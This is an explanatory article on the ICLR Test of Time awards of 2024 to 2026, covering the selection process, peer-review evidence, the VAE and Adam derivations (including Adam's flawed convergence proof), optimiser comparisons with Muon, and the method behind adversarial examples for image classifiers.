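# The ICLR Test of Time awards, 2024 to 2026, and the papers they honoured

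## How the winners are chosen, and from which papers

The ICLR Test of Time award is a yearly prize for machine learning papers that have had a lasting impact in the decade or so since they came out. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main conferences on neural networks, gives the award and first met in 2013. ICLR (2025) describes its subject as representation learning, commonly called deep learning. In this approach, a network learns which features of raw data matter, whereas older methods relied on features that engineers designed by hand. The organisers introduced the award in 2024, according to AIhub's *Congratulations to the #ICLR2024 test of time and outstanding paper award winners* (2024). Six papers have received it since, two of them as runners-up.

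All six concern the training of neural networks or what comes out of it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, researchers run examples through it and compute a loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are bad. They then compute the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter changes. Every parameter moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and the cycle starts again, often millions of times. In symbols, one step is

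θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step.

Adam, the 2025 winner, adjusts that step separately for each parameter. Two of the other papers introduced the variational autoencoder (VAE) and DCGAN, both generative models, which learn to produce new data resembling their training data. DCGAN trains an image generator against a second network trained to distinguish its images from real ones. Attention lets a network reweight the parts of its input at each output step. DDPG is an algorithm for reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with continuous actions, such as how hard to turn a joint. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" drew attention to adversarial examples, inputs with changes that a person barely sees but that cause the network to misclassify them.

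The last column of the table shows how the authors first presented each paper at ICLR. A few papers get an oral, which is a talk in the main hall. For the rest, the authors stand beside a poster and explain their work to whoever stops.

| Paper | Authors | Award year | Original ICLR | Rank | Presented as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes (VAE) | Kingma, Welling | 2024 | 2014 | Winner | Oral |
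| Intriguing properties of neural networks | Szegedy, Zaremba, Sutskever, Bruna, Erhan, Goodfellow, Fergus | 2024 | 2014 | Runner-up | Poster |
| Adam: A Method for Stochastic Optimization | Kingma, Ba | 2025 | 2015 | Winner | Poster |
| Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate (attention) | Bahdanau, Cho, Bengio | 2025 | 2015 | Runner-up | Oral |
| Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks (DCGAN) | Radford, Metz, Chintala | 2026 | 2016 | Winner | Poster |
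| Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning (DDPG) | Lillicrap, Hunt, Pritzel, Heess, Erez, Tassa, Silver, Wierstra | 2026 | 2016 | Winner | Poster |

Diederik Kingma is the only person with two papers on the list.

### Who decides

The program chairs, who run the selection of papers for that year's conference, choose the winners. For the first award, in 2024, they considered papers from both ICLR 2013 and ICLR 2014 (ICLR, 2024), so the oldest candidates were eleven years old. In 2025 the general chair joined them in choosing, and ICLR (2025) again named a winner and a runner-up. In 2026 the program chairs chose without the general chair, and ICLR (2026) listed two winners and no runner-up, without explaining the change.

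The announcements contain little else about procedure. Each year the chairs wrote a paragraph of praise for each paper. They published no shortlist or vote, and they did not explain how they handled conflicts of interest, which are hard to avoid in a field where the leading researchers have so often worked together. They looked for "lasting impact" but did not define it. They came closest in their 2026 praise for DDPG, where they wrote that the award goes to works that "fundamentally alter the trajectory of their field". The chairs may well have had a careful process, but outsiders can't check it.

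ICLR was much more open about how it chose the best new papers of 2026. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) described each step in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*. The program chairs first drew up a longlist of 36 papers. Area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a batch of papers, had flagged 20, and 17 qualified through very high review scores, with one paper in both groups. Each of the twelve committee members took three papers, asked specialists in the area for their opinion, and could normally send at most one forward. Seven members sent none, which left a shortlist of five. The committee voted on these, and the program chairs then gave two papers the main award and one an honourable mention. The committee also explained its conflict rules. Its chair had a conflict with one of the recognised papers, so he collected the votes but did not vote.

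Other conferences give similar awards and reveal more about them. For the 2026 Test of Time award of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* that a program chair of the 2016 conference had organised the search. All the papers from 2016 were considered and were narrowed to a shortlist of eight based on citations and scholarly reputation. Leading researchers in each subfield then gave their views. The single winner, *Asynchronous Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, is in the same area as DDPG, which ICLR honoured from the same year, and the two papers share two authors, Timothy Lillicrap and David Silver. Three years earlier, in ICML's *Test-of-Time Award* (2023), the chairs had at least said that they wanted papers that were "well cited and well followed up".

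The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is closer to ICLR in this respect. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2024 Test of Time Paper Awards*, Belgrave, Fan and colleagues (2024) honoured the original paper on generative adversarial networks and a paper on sequence-to-sequence learning, which uses one network to read a sentence and another to write its translation. They gave citation counts for both (over 85,000 and over 27,000) but described no procedure. They called the double award an exception, whereas ICLR has recognised two papers every time. Among ICLR's choices, DCGAN builds on the generative adversarial networks paper, and Bahdanau's attention relieves a bottleneck in the kind of network that the sequence-to-sequence paper made popular.

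### The size of the pool

A vague procedure matters less when there are few papers to consider, and the early ICLR conferences were small. ICLR's *Conference Proceedings* list 24 conference papers for 2013 and 35 for 2014. ICLR lists 31 for 2015, counting papers that appear as both orals and posters only once, and its *Accepted Papers (Conference Track)* lists 76 for 2016.

| ICLR | Papers in the pool | Orals | Posters only | Share of posters | Papers honoured |
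|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 24 | not marked | not marked | – | 0 |
| 2014 | 35 | 14 | 21 | 60% | 2 |
| 2015 | 31 | 11 | 20 | 65% | 2 |
| 2016 | 76 | 15 | 61 | 80% | 2 |

The chairs picked two papers from 59 in 2024, two from 31 in 2025 and two from 76 in 2026. Merit aside, a 2015 paper had about a one in sixteen chance of an award. A small group of chairs could read every paper in a pool of that size, or at least already know most of them.

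According to ICLR's *2026 Fact Sheet* (2026), the conference accepted 5,357 of 19,525 submissions in 2026, about seventy times as many papers as in 2016. These papers form the pool for the 2036 award. If four program chairs, the number ICLR has for 2027, divided them up, each would have more than 1,300 to read. Future chairs will need to filter the papers before they start reading, and the choice of filter will matter a good deal. For 2027 the conference has capped submissions at 20 papers per author and one for new authors, which may slow the growth of later pools but does not affect the 2036 pool.

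### Did the talks go to the right papers?

Four of the six honoured papers were posters. The early records are patchy, especially for 2014, but the schedule from ICLR (2014) lists Kingma and Welling's VAE paper as a talk at 9:40 a.m. on 15 April and "Intriguing properties" in the poster session that evening. dblp, a standard computer science bibliography, classifies the two papers the same way in *ICLR 2014* (2014).

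At first sight this reflects badly on whoever handed out the talks: they gave the main hall to other papers and left Adam, of all things, standing beside a board. But most papers in each pool were posters. Suppose someone had drawn two papers at random from the 2014 list, two from the 2015 list and two from the 2016 list. The expected number of posters is

2 × 0.60 + 2 × 0.65 + 2 × 0.80 ≈ 4.1

and the real number is 4. Including 2013 hardly changes this. The list for that year does not mark orals, but 14 of the 24 papers have a video of a talk, and treating those as orals brings the expected number to 3.9. On this evidence an oral neither raised nor lowered a paper's chance of an award.

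Six papers are thin evidence, though, and could easily fail to reveal a moderate advantage for orals. Even if all six had been posters, that would have proved little, because it would happen by luck alone about one time in eleven.

Citation counts provide a larger but imperfect sample. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), with counts dated 12 December 2025, gives a median of 23.5 citations for 490 ICLR orals and 12 for 9,290 posters. The gap between the means is wider, about 453 against 122, because a few very highly cited papers raise the averages. This suggests that the people who assign talks have some ability to recognise papers that will matter, but it could also mean that talks bring papers more readers. The dataset has no ICLR papers from 2015 or 2016 and marks the VAE paper as a poster, so its labels for the early years may be unreliable.

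### Strong papers without an award

Because only two papers are honoured each year, some good ones go without an award. The most obvious example from the 2015 conference is *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014), by Karen Simonyan and Andrew Zisserman. The paper tested how depth affects an image classifier, using very small filters throughout, and found large gains at 16 to 19 layers. Its networks, known as VGG, took first place in one track and second in another at the 2014 ImageNet challenge, the field's main image recognition contest. ICLR gave the paper a talk. AMiner's undated page for it lists 144,185 citations, more than three times the VAE paper's count in the December 2025 analysis, although the two sources may count differently.

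VGG would have been a very strong candidate on citations alone. Perhaps the chairs preferred methods that are still in daily use. In 2025 they wrote of impact on machine learning "today", and both Adam and attention meet that criterion more easily than VGG, a 2014 image classifier. This is only a guess, and it fits 2026 less well, because that year the chairs honoured DCGAN while acknowledging that image generation had since moved to other techniques.

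The same 2015 pool contained a sequel to one of the papers honoured the year before. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, 2014), written with Jon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, took up the weakness that "Intriguing properties" had exposed. The sequel seems to have become the more cited paper, with 12,890 citations against 10,943 in Academic Influence's undated profile, *Ian Goodfellow*. Those figures must be old, because the December 2025 analysis has "Intriguing properties" at 19,316, so only their order is of much use. The 2025 chairs gave no reasons for the papers they left out, though they may understandably not have wanted to honour adversarial examples two years running.

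The 2016 papers that did not win included *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, a poster, and *Deep Compression*, a talk. The first addressed the same kind of problem as DDPG with a better way to estimate how much better an action is than the average one, and many later reinforcement learning systems adopted it. *Deep Compression* shrank trained networks by removing connections and storing the remaining parameters with fewer bits. These four papers, two talks and two posters, follow no pattern either.

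The strangest absence is *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, the 2013 paper behind word2vec, which showed how to turn words into lists of numbers so that words with similar uses end up close together. In the December 2025 analysis it has 47,498 citations, slightly more than the VAE paper's 45,209. However, dblp's *ICLR Workshop Track 2013* (2013) lists it as a poster in the workshop track, which ran alongside the main conference and had a separate list of papers. The 2024 chairs wrote that they had examined papers from ICLR 2013 and 2014, but did not state whether workshop papers were eligible.

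If only conference papers were eligible, the chairs' decision in 2024 matches a simple ranking by citations. In the analysis, the VAE paper ranks first for 2014, "Intriguing properties" second and *Network In Network* a distant third with 10,288 citations, while the three most cited papers for 2013 all come from the workshop track. If workshop papers were also eligible, the chairs passed over the most cited paper of ICLR's first two years.

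### What reviewers could have known

It is unclear whether anyone could have made these choices at the time, though they look easy in hindsight. The best evidence comes from NeurIPS 2014, where the program chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested their own reviewers by sending about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, chosen at random, to two separate committees. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. On average, each committee therefore rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. Two committees flipping weighted coins would have agreed on under a quarter of each other's acceptances, so the reviewers did better than chance, though not by as much as many people had assumed.

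Seven years later Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, went back to the data. They split each review score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + generosity of the reviewer + personal opinion

The first part of a score is the quality that all reviewers of a paper agree on, the second is a reviewer's habit of marking high or low, and the third is whatever remains, which is treated as personal opinion. With the second part removed, shared quality and personal opinion accounted for almost equal amounts of the variance (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variance depended on who reviewed the paper.

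They then compared the scores with later citations, using a logarithmic scale so that a few famous papers would not dominate the result. For the 414 accepted papers, the correlation was 0.051, with a standard error of 0.049, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reviewers' answers to a separate question about whether a paper might have a major impact were slightly better predictors, at 0.16. The best predictor, at 0.25, was reviewers' confidence in their own reviews, which Cortes and Lawrence suspect partly reflects how clearly a paper is written. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, quality scores did correlate with citations, at 0.22, and they conclude that reviewers are better at spotting weak papers than strong ones.

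The near-zero correlation is partly to be expected, because accepted papers mostly have high scores and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the two quantities barely varies. Among accepted papers, the only ones eligible for a Test of Time award, the score did not help predict which would be influential. This does not show that reviewers know nothing about quality.

The 2021 NeurIPS chairs repeated the experiment and again found that about half of the accepted list would have changed on a second run, as they report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023). *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared ICLR review scores with a measure of disruptiveness, roughly the degree to which later researchers build on a paper instead of its predecessors. The correlation was at most 0.005 in either direction, and accepted and rejected papers had about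 the same average disruptiveness. The old review scores therefore look like a poor filter if the chairs of 2036 need one for their 5,357 papers.

Rejected papers are not eligible for the award, so a later jury cannot correct reviewers' mistakes in rejecting them. Cortes and Lawrence found that the most cited paper rejected from NeurIPS 2014 had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. Those two were very probably the pair that NeurIPS honoured in 2024, which are well ahead of the rest of their year in the December 2025 citation counts. In the same data, ICLR's most cited rejected paper has 19,629 citations, slightly more than "Intriguing properties of neural networks".

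## Papers that rest on a derivation: variational autoencoders and Adam

Kingma's two papers rely largely on mathematical arguments. The derivation behind the VAE has held up since 2013. Adam became the default way to train neural networks even though its convergence proof turned out to be wrong.

### The variational autoencoder

Suppose that every image x in a dataset came from a few hidden numbers z, the latent variables. For a handwritten digit, these might be its slant and the thickness of its strokes. The model draws z from a simple distribution p(z), called the prior, and a neural network turns z into a distribution over images, p(x|z). Training should find the parameters that make the real images as probable as possible, but the probability of an image is

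p(x) = ∫ p(z) p(x|z) dz

which adds up the contributions of every possible z. With a neural network inside the integral, there is no practical way to compute it. The same integral gets in the way of the reverse question, which is what values of z probably produced a given image, because Bayes' rule gives p(z|x) = p(z) p(x|z) / p(x).

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, got round this with a second network. This network, the encoder, takes an image and outputs q(z|x), an approximation to p(z|x). The first network, which goes from z back to an image, is the decoder. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two are the same. If E stands for an average over values of z drawn from q(z|x), the encoder's error is

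KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) = E[log q(z|x) − log p(z|x)]

Replacing log p(z|x) with log p(x,z) − log p(x) and rearranging gives

log p(x) = KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z|x)) + E[log p(x,z) − log q(z|x)]

Nobody can compute the divergence on the right, but since it is never negative, the last term can never exceed log p(x). That term is the lower bound, and everything in it is computable. Because p(x,z) = p(z) p(x|z), it also equals

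E[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The first part is high when the decoder can reconstruct the image from z. The second is a penalty that grows as the encoder's output moves away from the prior. Raising the bound makes the data more probable, brings the encoder closer to the true p(z|x), or both.

One difficulty remained. The encoder's parameters determine the distribution from which z comes, and a gradient can't pass through a random draw. Kingma and Welling had the encoder output a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent variable, and then set

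z = μ + σε

where ε is noise from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). This z has the same distribution as a direct draw, but the randomness now comes from outside the network. Once ε is fixed, z is an ordinary function of μ and σ, so the gradient can run from the decoder through z to the encoder. This is the reparameterization trick.

Take μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and a draw of ε = 0.4. Then z = 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 1.2, and z changes at a rate of 1 as μ changes and 0.4 as σ changes. The penalty needs no sampling, because the divergence from a standard normal prior has an exact formula:

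½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²) = ½(1 + 0.25 − 1 + 1.386) ≈ 0.82

The penalty falls to zero at μ = 0 and σ = 1, but if the encoder gave those values for every image, z would contain no information about the image.

Researchers could already estimate such gradients by multiplying the function of interest by the gradient of log q, but Kingma and Welling rejected this method because its estimates vary too much from draw to draw. For example, with the same μ and σ, suppose the function is z itself, whose average rises at a rate of exactly 1 as μ rises. The reparameterized estimate is 1 on every draw. The older estimate is z(z − μ)/σ², which is 0.96 when ε = 0.4 and −0.64 when ε = −0.4, and its standard deviation is about 2.4.

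The experiments were small. Kingma and Welling used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and Frey Face, a much smaller set of pictures of one man's face. The encoder and decoder each had 500 hidden units for MNIST and 200 for Frey Face. Each training step used 100 images and a single draw of z per image. They mainly compared the VAE with wake-sleep, a 1995 algorithm that also trains an encoder and a decoder but gives them separate objectives that together do not form a bound on the likelihood. With the same encoder, the VAE converged considerably faster and reached a better lower bound for every number of latent variables they tried. Training took 20 to 40 minutes per million images on an ordinary processor. Surplus latent variables did not cause overfitting, and Kingma and Welling attributed this to the penalty term.

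This comparison somewhat favours the VAE, because the VAE optimises the lower bound directly and wake-sleep does not. Kingma and Welling therefore also estimated the likelihood itself. They used a smaller model with 100 hidden units and three latent variables, because the estimates became unreliable with many more latent variables. In this test they added a third method, Monte Carlo EM, which draws new samples of z for each image and was too slow for the full MNIST set. They acknowledged that wake-sleep has the advantage of handling discrete latent variables, whereas their method needs continuous ones.

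ICLR's 2024 announcement did not dwell on these results, but said the paper's lasting value is "rooted in its elegance" and credited it with bringing together deep learning and large-scale probabilistic inference. It also mentioned a concurrent paper, *Stochastic Backpropagation and Approximate Inference in Deep Generative Models* by Rezende, Mohamed and Wierstra (2014), which had the same main ingredients: a recognition model (another name for the encoder), a lower bound and a rule for passing gradients through random variables. Kingma and Welling noted that the two groups had worked independently. The other paper appeared at ICML and so was not eligible for ICLR's award, which is partly why only one group was credited for a joint discovery. Wierstra received an ICLR award in 2026 as a co-author of the DDPG paper.

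### VAEs inside other image generators

VAEs are now a common component of diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Working on every pixel is expensive, so developers first train an autoencoder to compress images into a smaller latent space. The diffusion model works in that space, and the decoder turns the result back into pixels. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) describes this as the standard strategy for diffusion transformers, most of which still relied on a VAE for compression. The VAE has thus kept its place in image generation, though another model now does most of the generating. (GANs, the other generative models among the honoured papers, come later in this reference.)

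The same 2025 paper challenges even this role. It criticises the usual VAE encoders for their outdated architecture, for latent spaces with too few dimensions to hold much information, and for learning only to reconstruct pixels, which produces representations that capture an image's content poorly. It proposes replacing them with a representation autoencoder, which keeps an existing encoder trained to extract useful features from images, such as DINO, SigLIP or MAE, unchanged and trains only a decoder. Diffusion models trained in the resulting latent space converged faster and produced better images, although the larger space required changes to make diffusion work well.

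According to *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), the first version of this replacement worked poorly with classifier-free guidance, the usual method of steering a diffusion model towards what the user asked for, and needed a second, weaker diffusion model instead. The improved version does not need the extra model, and it uses features from all the encoder's layers, whereas earlier work used only the last. If this approach becomes standard, image generators will still have an encoder and decoder but will no longer use the probabilistic derivation that the chairs admired.

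### How Adam works

Kingma and Welling trained their VAEs with AdaGrad, which divides each parameter's step by the square root of the sum of its past squared gradients. That sum can only grow, so the steps keep shrinking. A later method, RMSProp, uses a running average in which old gradients fade. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, added a running average of the gradient itself and a correction for the fact that both averages start at zero. At step t, with gradient g, Adam computes for each parameter

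m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

m̂ = m / (1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v / (1 − β₂ᵗ)

θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, not noise as before. The default settings are η = 0.001, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. The table shows how the first step is calculated for two parameters whose gradients differ by a factor of a hundred.

| Gradient | m | v | m̂ | v̂ | Adam's step | Without correction | Plain gradient descent |
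|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.0032 | 0.01 |

Both parameters move by almost exactly the learning rate. Without the correction, m would be ten times too small and √v about 32 times too small, so the step would be about 3.2 times the right size. If the gradient stayed constant, the uncorrected step would reach about 6.6 times the right size around the twelfth step and would still be 3.2 times the right size at the hundredth.

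Later steps are smaller when successive gradients differ in sign, because positive and negative values cancel in m̂ but not in v̂. The learning rate therefore roughly limits how far any parameter moves in one step, whatever the scale of the loss. This makes a sensible learning rate much easier to guess, and probably explains much of Adam's popularity.

Kingma and Ba compared Adam with other optimisers after searching a dense grid of settings for each. On a simple classifier for MNIST, Adam was about as fast as gradient descent with momentum (which also averages past gradients), and both beat AdaGrad. On film reviews, represented by which of 10,000 common words they contained, most gradients are zero at any given step. Adam matched AdaGrad on this task, and both beat momentum by a large margin. Adam was also the fastest on a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On a convolutional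 network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was only marginally better than momentum. The plots show training loss, so they are evidence of speed but provide little information about accuracy on new data.

Kingma and Ba tested Adam's bias correction separately by training a VAE with a wide range of settings. Without the correction, training became unstable in the early epochs when β₂ was close to 1.

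### The proof that failed

Kingma and Ba also offered a proof that Adam converges. They assumed that the loss may change at every step and measured the algorithm's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best fixed parameters chosen in hindsight:

R(T) = Σ [fₜ(θₜ) − fₜ(θ*)]

Kingma and Ba's theorem stated that regret grows no faster than √T, so the average regret R(T)/T shrinks to zero. It required convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no separate dips to get stuck in), bounded gradients, a learning rate that falls as 1/√t and a β₁ that decays over time. Neural network losses are not convex, and they acknowledged that their analysis did not cover such losses.

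The mistake came to light at ICLR 2018. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, traced it to a sum of terms of the form

(√vₜ/ηₜ − √vₜ₋₁/ηₜ₋₁) × (distance from the best parameters)²

Kingma and Ba had replaced each squared distance with its largest possible value so that neighbouring terms in the sum would cancel. This is valid only if the bracket is never negative, so the effective learning rate η/√v must never rise. It never rises in AdaGrad, but it can in Adam, because v shrinks after a large gradient has passed.

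Their counterexample has a single parameter x between −1 and 1. The slope of the loss is C at one step and −1 at the next two, over and over, with C greater than 2. The slopes add up to more than zero, so the best choice is x = −1. Reddi and colleagues set β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 1/(1 + C²) and proved that Adam ends up at x = +1, the worst point available. Take C = 3, which makes β₂ = 0.1. Once v has settled into its cycle, its values at the three steps are about 8.21, 1.72 and 1.07, and in units of the learning rate x moves by

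−3/√8.21 + 1/√1.72 + 1/√1.07 ≈ −1.05 + 0.76 + 0.97 = +0.68

per cycle. Plain gradient descent would move by −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, in the right direction. The large gradient is the one that matters here, and Adam divides it by roughly its own size.

Nobody would train a network with β₂ = 0.1, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ < √β₂, which include the defaults, there is a convex problem on which Adam fails. They proposed a variant, AMSGrad, which divides by the largest v so far, so the effective learning rate never rises. A year later, in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that the AMSGrad proof also had an error, in how it handled settings that change over time, and repaired it.

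In *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute Adam's success in practice to the order in which the problem and settings are chosen. Reddi and colleagues fixed β₁ and β₂ and then looked for a problem on which Adam would fail, whereas practitioners start with a problem and then tune the settings. Zhang and colleagues proved that for a given class of problems, convex or not, Adam converges if β₂ is above some threshold and β₁ < √β₂. In general, it converges only to the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, which may not be the best point. If β₂ is too low, Adam can diverge to infinity. The threshold is higher for smaller batches (the groups of examples used at each step), so they advise raising β₂ first when a run is unstable, especially if the batches are small.

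The counterexamples have also become stronger. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) gives one for every fixed choice of β₁ and β₂, using slopes of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, where δ is a small number that depends on the settings. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because the problem is again chosen after the settings. The average regret settles at 2δ/3, which can be very small. Several of Adam's relatives fail on the same example, as does Muon, its main current rival, so this failure is a poor reason to switch between Adam and Muon.

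ICLR gave a best paper award in 2018 to the paper that refuted Adam's convergence proof, and the Test of Time award in 2025 to the paper that contained it. The two awards are consistent, because in 2025 ICLR praised Adam for faster and more stable training and for its adoption across many fields, and did not mention the theorem. The theorem had never covered neural networks, so few users can have depended on it. AMSGrad had the better guarantee, yet Heilman and Mohanty observe that Adam still seems to be more widely used. Practitioners do rely on the short derivation about step sizes and bias correction, which was correct. The award is sound as a judgement of usefulness, but it is not evidence that the mathematics in a winning paper is correct.

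### AdamW, Muon and the current contest

Most large language models, including Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, are trained with AdamW, a modified version of Adam introduced by Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter. It changes how Adam handles weight decay, which shrinks all parameters slightly at each step to keep them from growing too large. The obvious method is to add the shrinkage to the gradient, but Adam then divides it by √v̂, so parameters with large gradients shrink too little. AdamW instead subtracts ηλθ separately, where λ sets the strength of the decay.

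Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues proposed in 2024, departs further from Adam. Adam treats every parameter separately, although most parameters in a network belong to matrices. Muon takes the running average of the gradients for a whole matrix, which can be written as UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, or the strengths of the update's different directions. It replaces this average with approximately UVᵀ, in which every direction has equal strength. Computing UVᵀ exactly is slow, so Muon repeatedly applies a polynomial that pushes all the strengths towards 1.

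*The Polar Express* (2025), by Noah Amsel, David Persson, Christopher Musco and Robert Gower, improves this step. ICLR gave it an honourable mention among the new papers of 2026, a year after Adam's award. It uses the best polynomial for each round, judged by the worst-case error, instead of repeating one polynomial. For a weak direction with strength 0.01, Muon's usual polynomial raises the strength to about 0.034 in the first round, and the new one raises it to about 0.08. In tests on a GPT-2 model with one to ten billion tokens (word fragments) of text, the change consistently lowered the loss.

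Whether Muon beats AdamW depends on the measure used and how carefully AdamW is tuned. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. Earlier papers had often reported that a new method was twice as fast. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in a widely copied AdamW recipe could double the speed for a model of 100 million parameters. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no method was more than 1.4 times as fast, measured by the amount of text needed to reach a given loss. For Muon and SOAP, another method that works on whole matrices, the advantage fell to about 1.1 times at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size Muon did no better than AdamW on benchmark tasks, averaging 66.98 against 67.15. From their fitted trend, the researchers predicted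 that Muon would fall slightly behind at 7 billion parameters.

Larger experiments at NVIDIA do not support this. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 72 billion parameters, 8 billion of them active for any one token, and found that Muon and SOAP consistently beat AdamW. Batch size may explain much of the disagreement. NVIDIA used batches of up to 100 million tokens, and AdamW deteriorated at the largest sizes while Muon and SOAP did not. Companies that spread training over very many chips want large batches, so this advantage could matter more to them than a 10% speedup.

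In very small models, the time taken by Muon's extra computation can cancel its gains. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) compared Muon with AdamW on such models, trained on a single chip. Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs with equal data. With equal training time, it kept a lead of about 20% on images, but AdamW was 3% to 7% better on language. Muon's update took more than half of the training time, against less than a tenth for AdamW, though faster code would narrow that gap. Muon also still relies on AdamW for the parameters it is unsuited to, including the layers that convert words into numbers and back. In these small language models, AdamW handled 58% to 73% of all parameters.

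All these comparisons concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Developers then fine-tune a model on narrower data, where the evidence conflicts. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) carried out almost 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on models of 30 to 600 million parameters. Muon reached the lower pretraining loss throughout. But once there was enough pretraining data, the AdamW models learned the new task better and forgot less of what they knew. On a set of mathematics questions, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest, which suggests that AdamW would do better at the sizes people use.

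*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on about 160 tokens per parameter. After pretraining and fine-tuning with Muon, the model solved 33.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 27.8% with AdamW in both stages. These figures are benchmark scores, whereas Li and colleagues measured loss and forgetting, so both results could be correct. If so, a developer who cares mainly about the new task would have reason to prefer Muon, while one who needs to preserve the model's earlier knowledge might still do better with AdamW.

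## Papers that rest on controlled comparisons: adversarial examples and attention

The runners-up of 2024 and 2025 contain little theory. Their main evidence comes from controlled comparisons. The 2024 paper compares images altered to cause misclassification with images altered at random, and the 2025 paper compares a translation network that uses attention with one that doesn't.

### Single units and random directions

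For a given input, each unit in a neural network outputs one number, called its activation. A layer of 1,000 units turns an image into 1,000 numbers, or a point in a space with 1,000 dimensions. Researchers often tried to understand a unit by finding the images that activated it most and looking for a common feature. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) asked whether there was good reason to single out individual units in this way.

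Write φ(x) for a layer's activations on an image x. Picking out one unit means measuring φ(x) along that unit's axis. Szegedy and colleagues instead measured it along a random direction v, which mixes all the units together, and found the images with the highest values of

⟨φ(x), v⟩ = v₁φ₁(x) + v₂φ₂(x) + …

They did this for a convolutional network trained on MNIST digits and for AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier, using images not used in training. The top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as the top images for a unit. One random direction, for example, favoured digits with a round top stroke. They concluded that there is "no distinction" between units and random combinations of units, and that the meaning is in the space as a whole.

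They judged this by eye from a few short rows of images, which is weak evidence because people easily find a theme in ten pictures. Nobody rated the rows blind or counted how many had a theme. *Network Dissection* (2017) describes a test that counts how many visual concepts can be matched to units, then repeats the matching after a random rotation of the space, which replaces every unit with a mixture of units. If single units matched concepts no better than mixtures do, the count should have stayed about the same. In one layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, it fell by 80%. A longer version, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in a second network too.

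So the claim was too strong as stated, but researchers who study the insides of networks have still moved from studying units to studying directions. A network can represent more features than it has units if each feature gets its own direction and the directions overlap a little. In this arrangement, called superposition, a single unit may respond to several unrelated things. But these researchers look for specific directions that emerged in training, and a random direction is unlikely to be one of them. ICLR did not mention this half of the paper in its 2024 announcement.

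### The smallest change that fools a network

The other half introduced adversarial examples. Given an image x and a wrong label l, Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change r that makes the classifier f answer l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

Here ‖r‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. An exact solution is out of reach for a neural network, so they minimised

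c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l)

and searched for a value of c, the price of a larger change, at which the network gave the label l. The procedure resembles training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the gradient alters the image.

The method worked on every image tested, in small MNIST networks, in AlexNet and in a network with about a billion parameters trained on ten million YouTube images. For AlexNet, the average distortion over 64 randomly chosen images was 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. AlexNet labelled every altered image in the paper's illustration as an ostrich.

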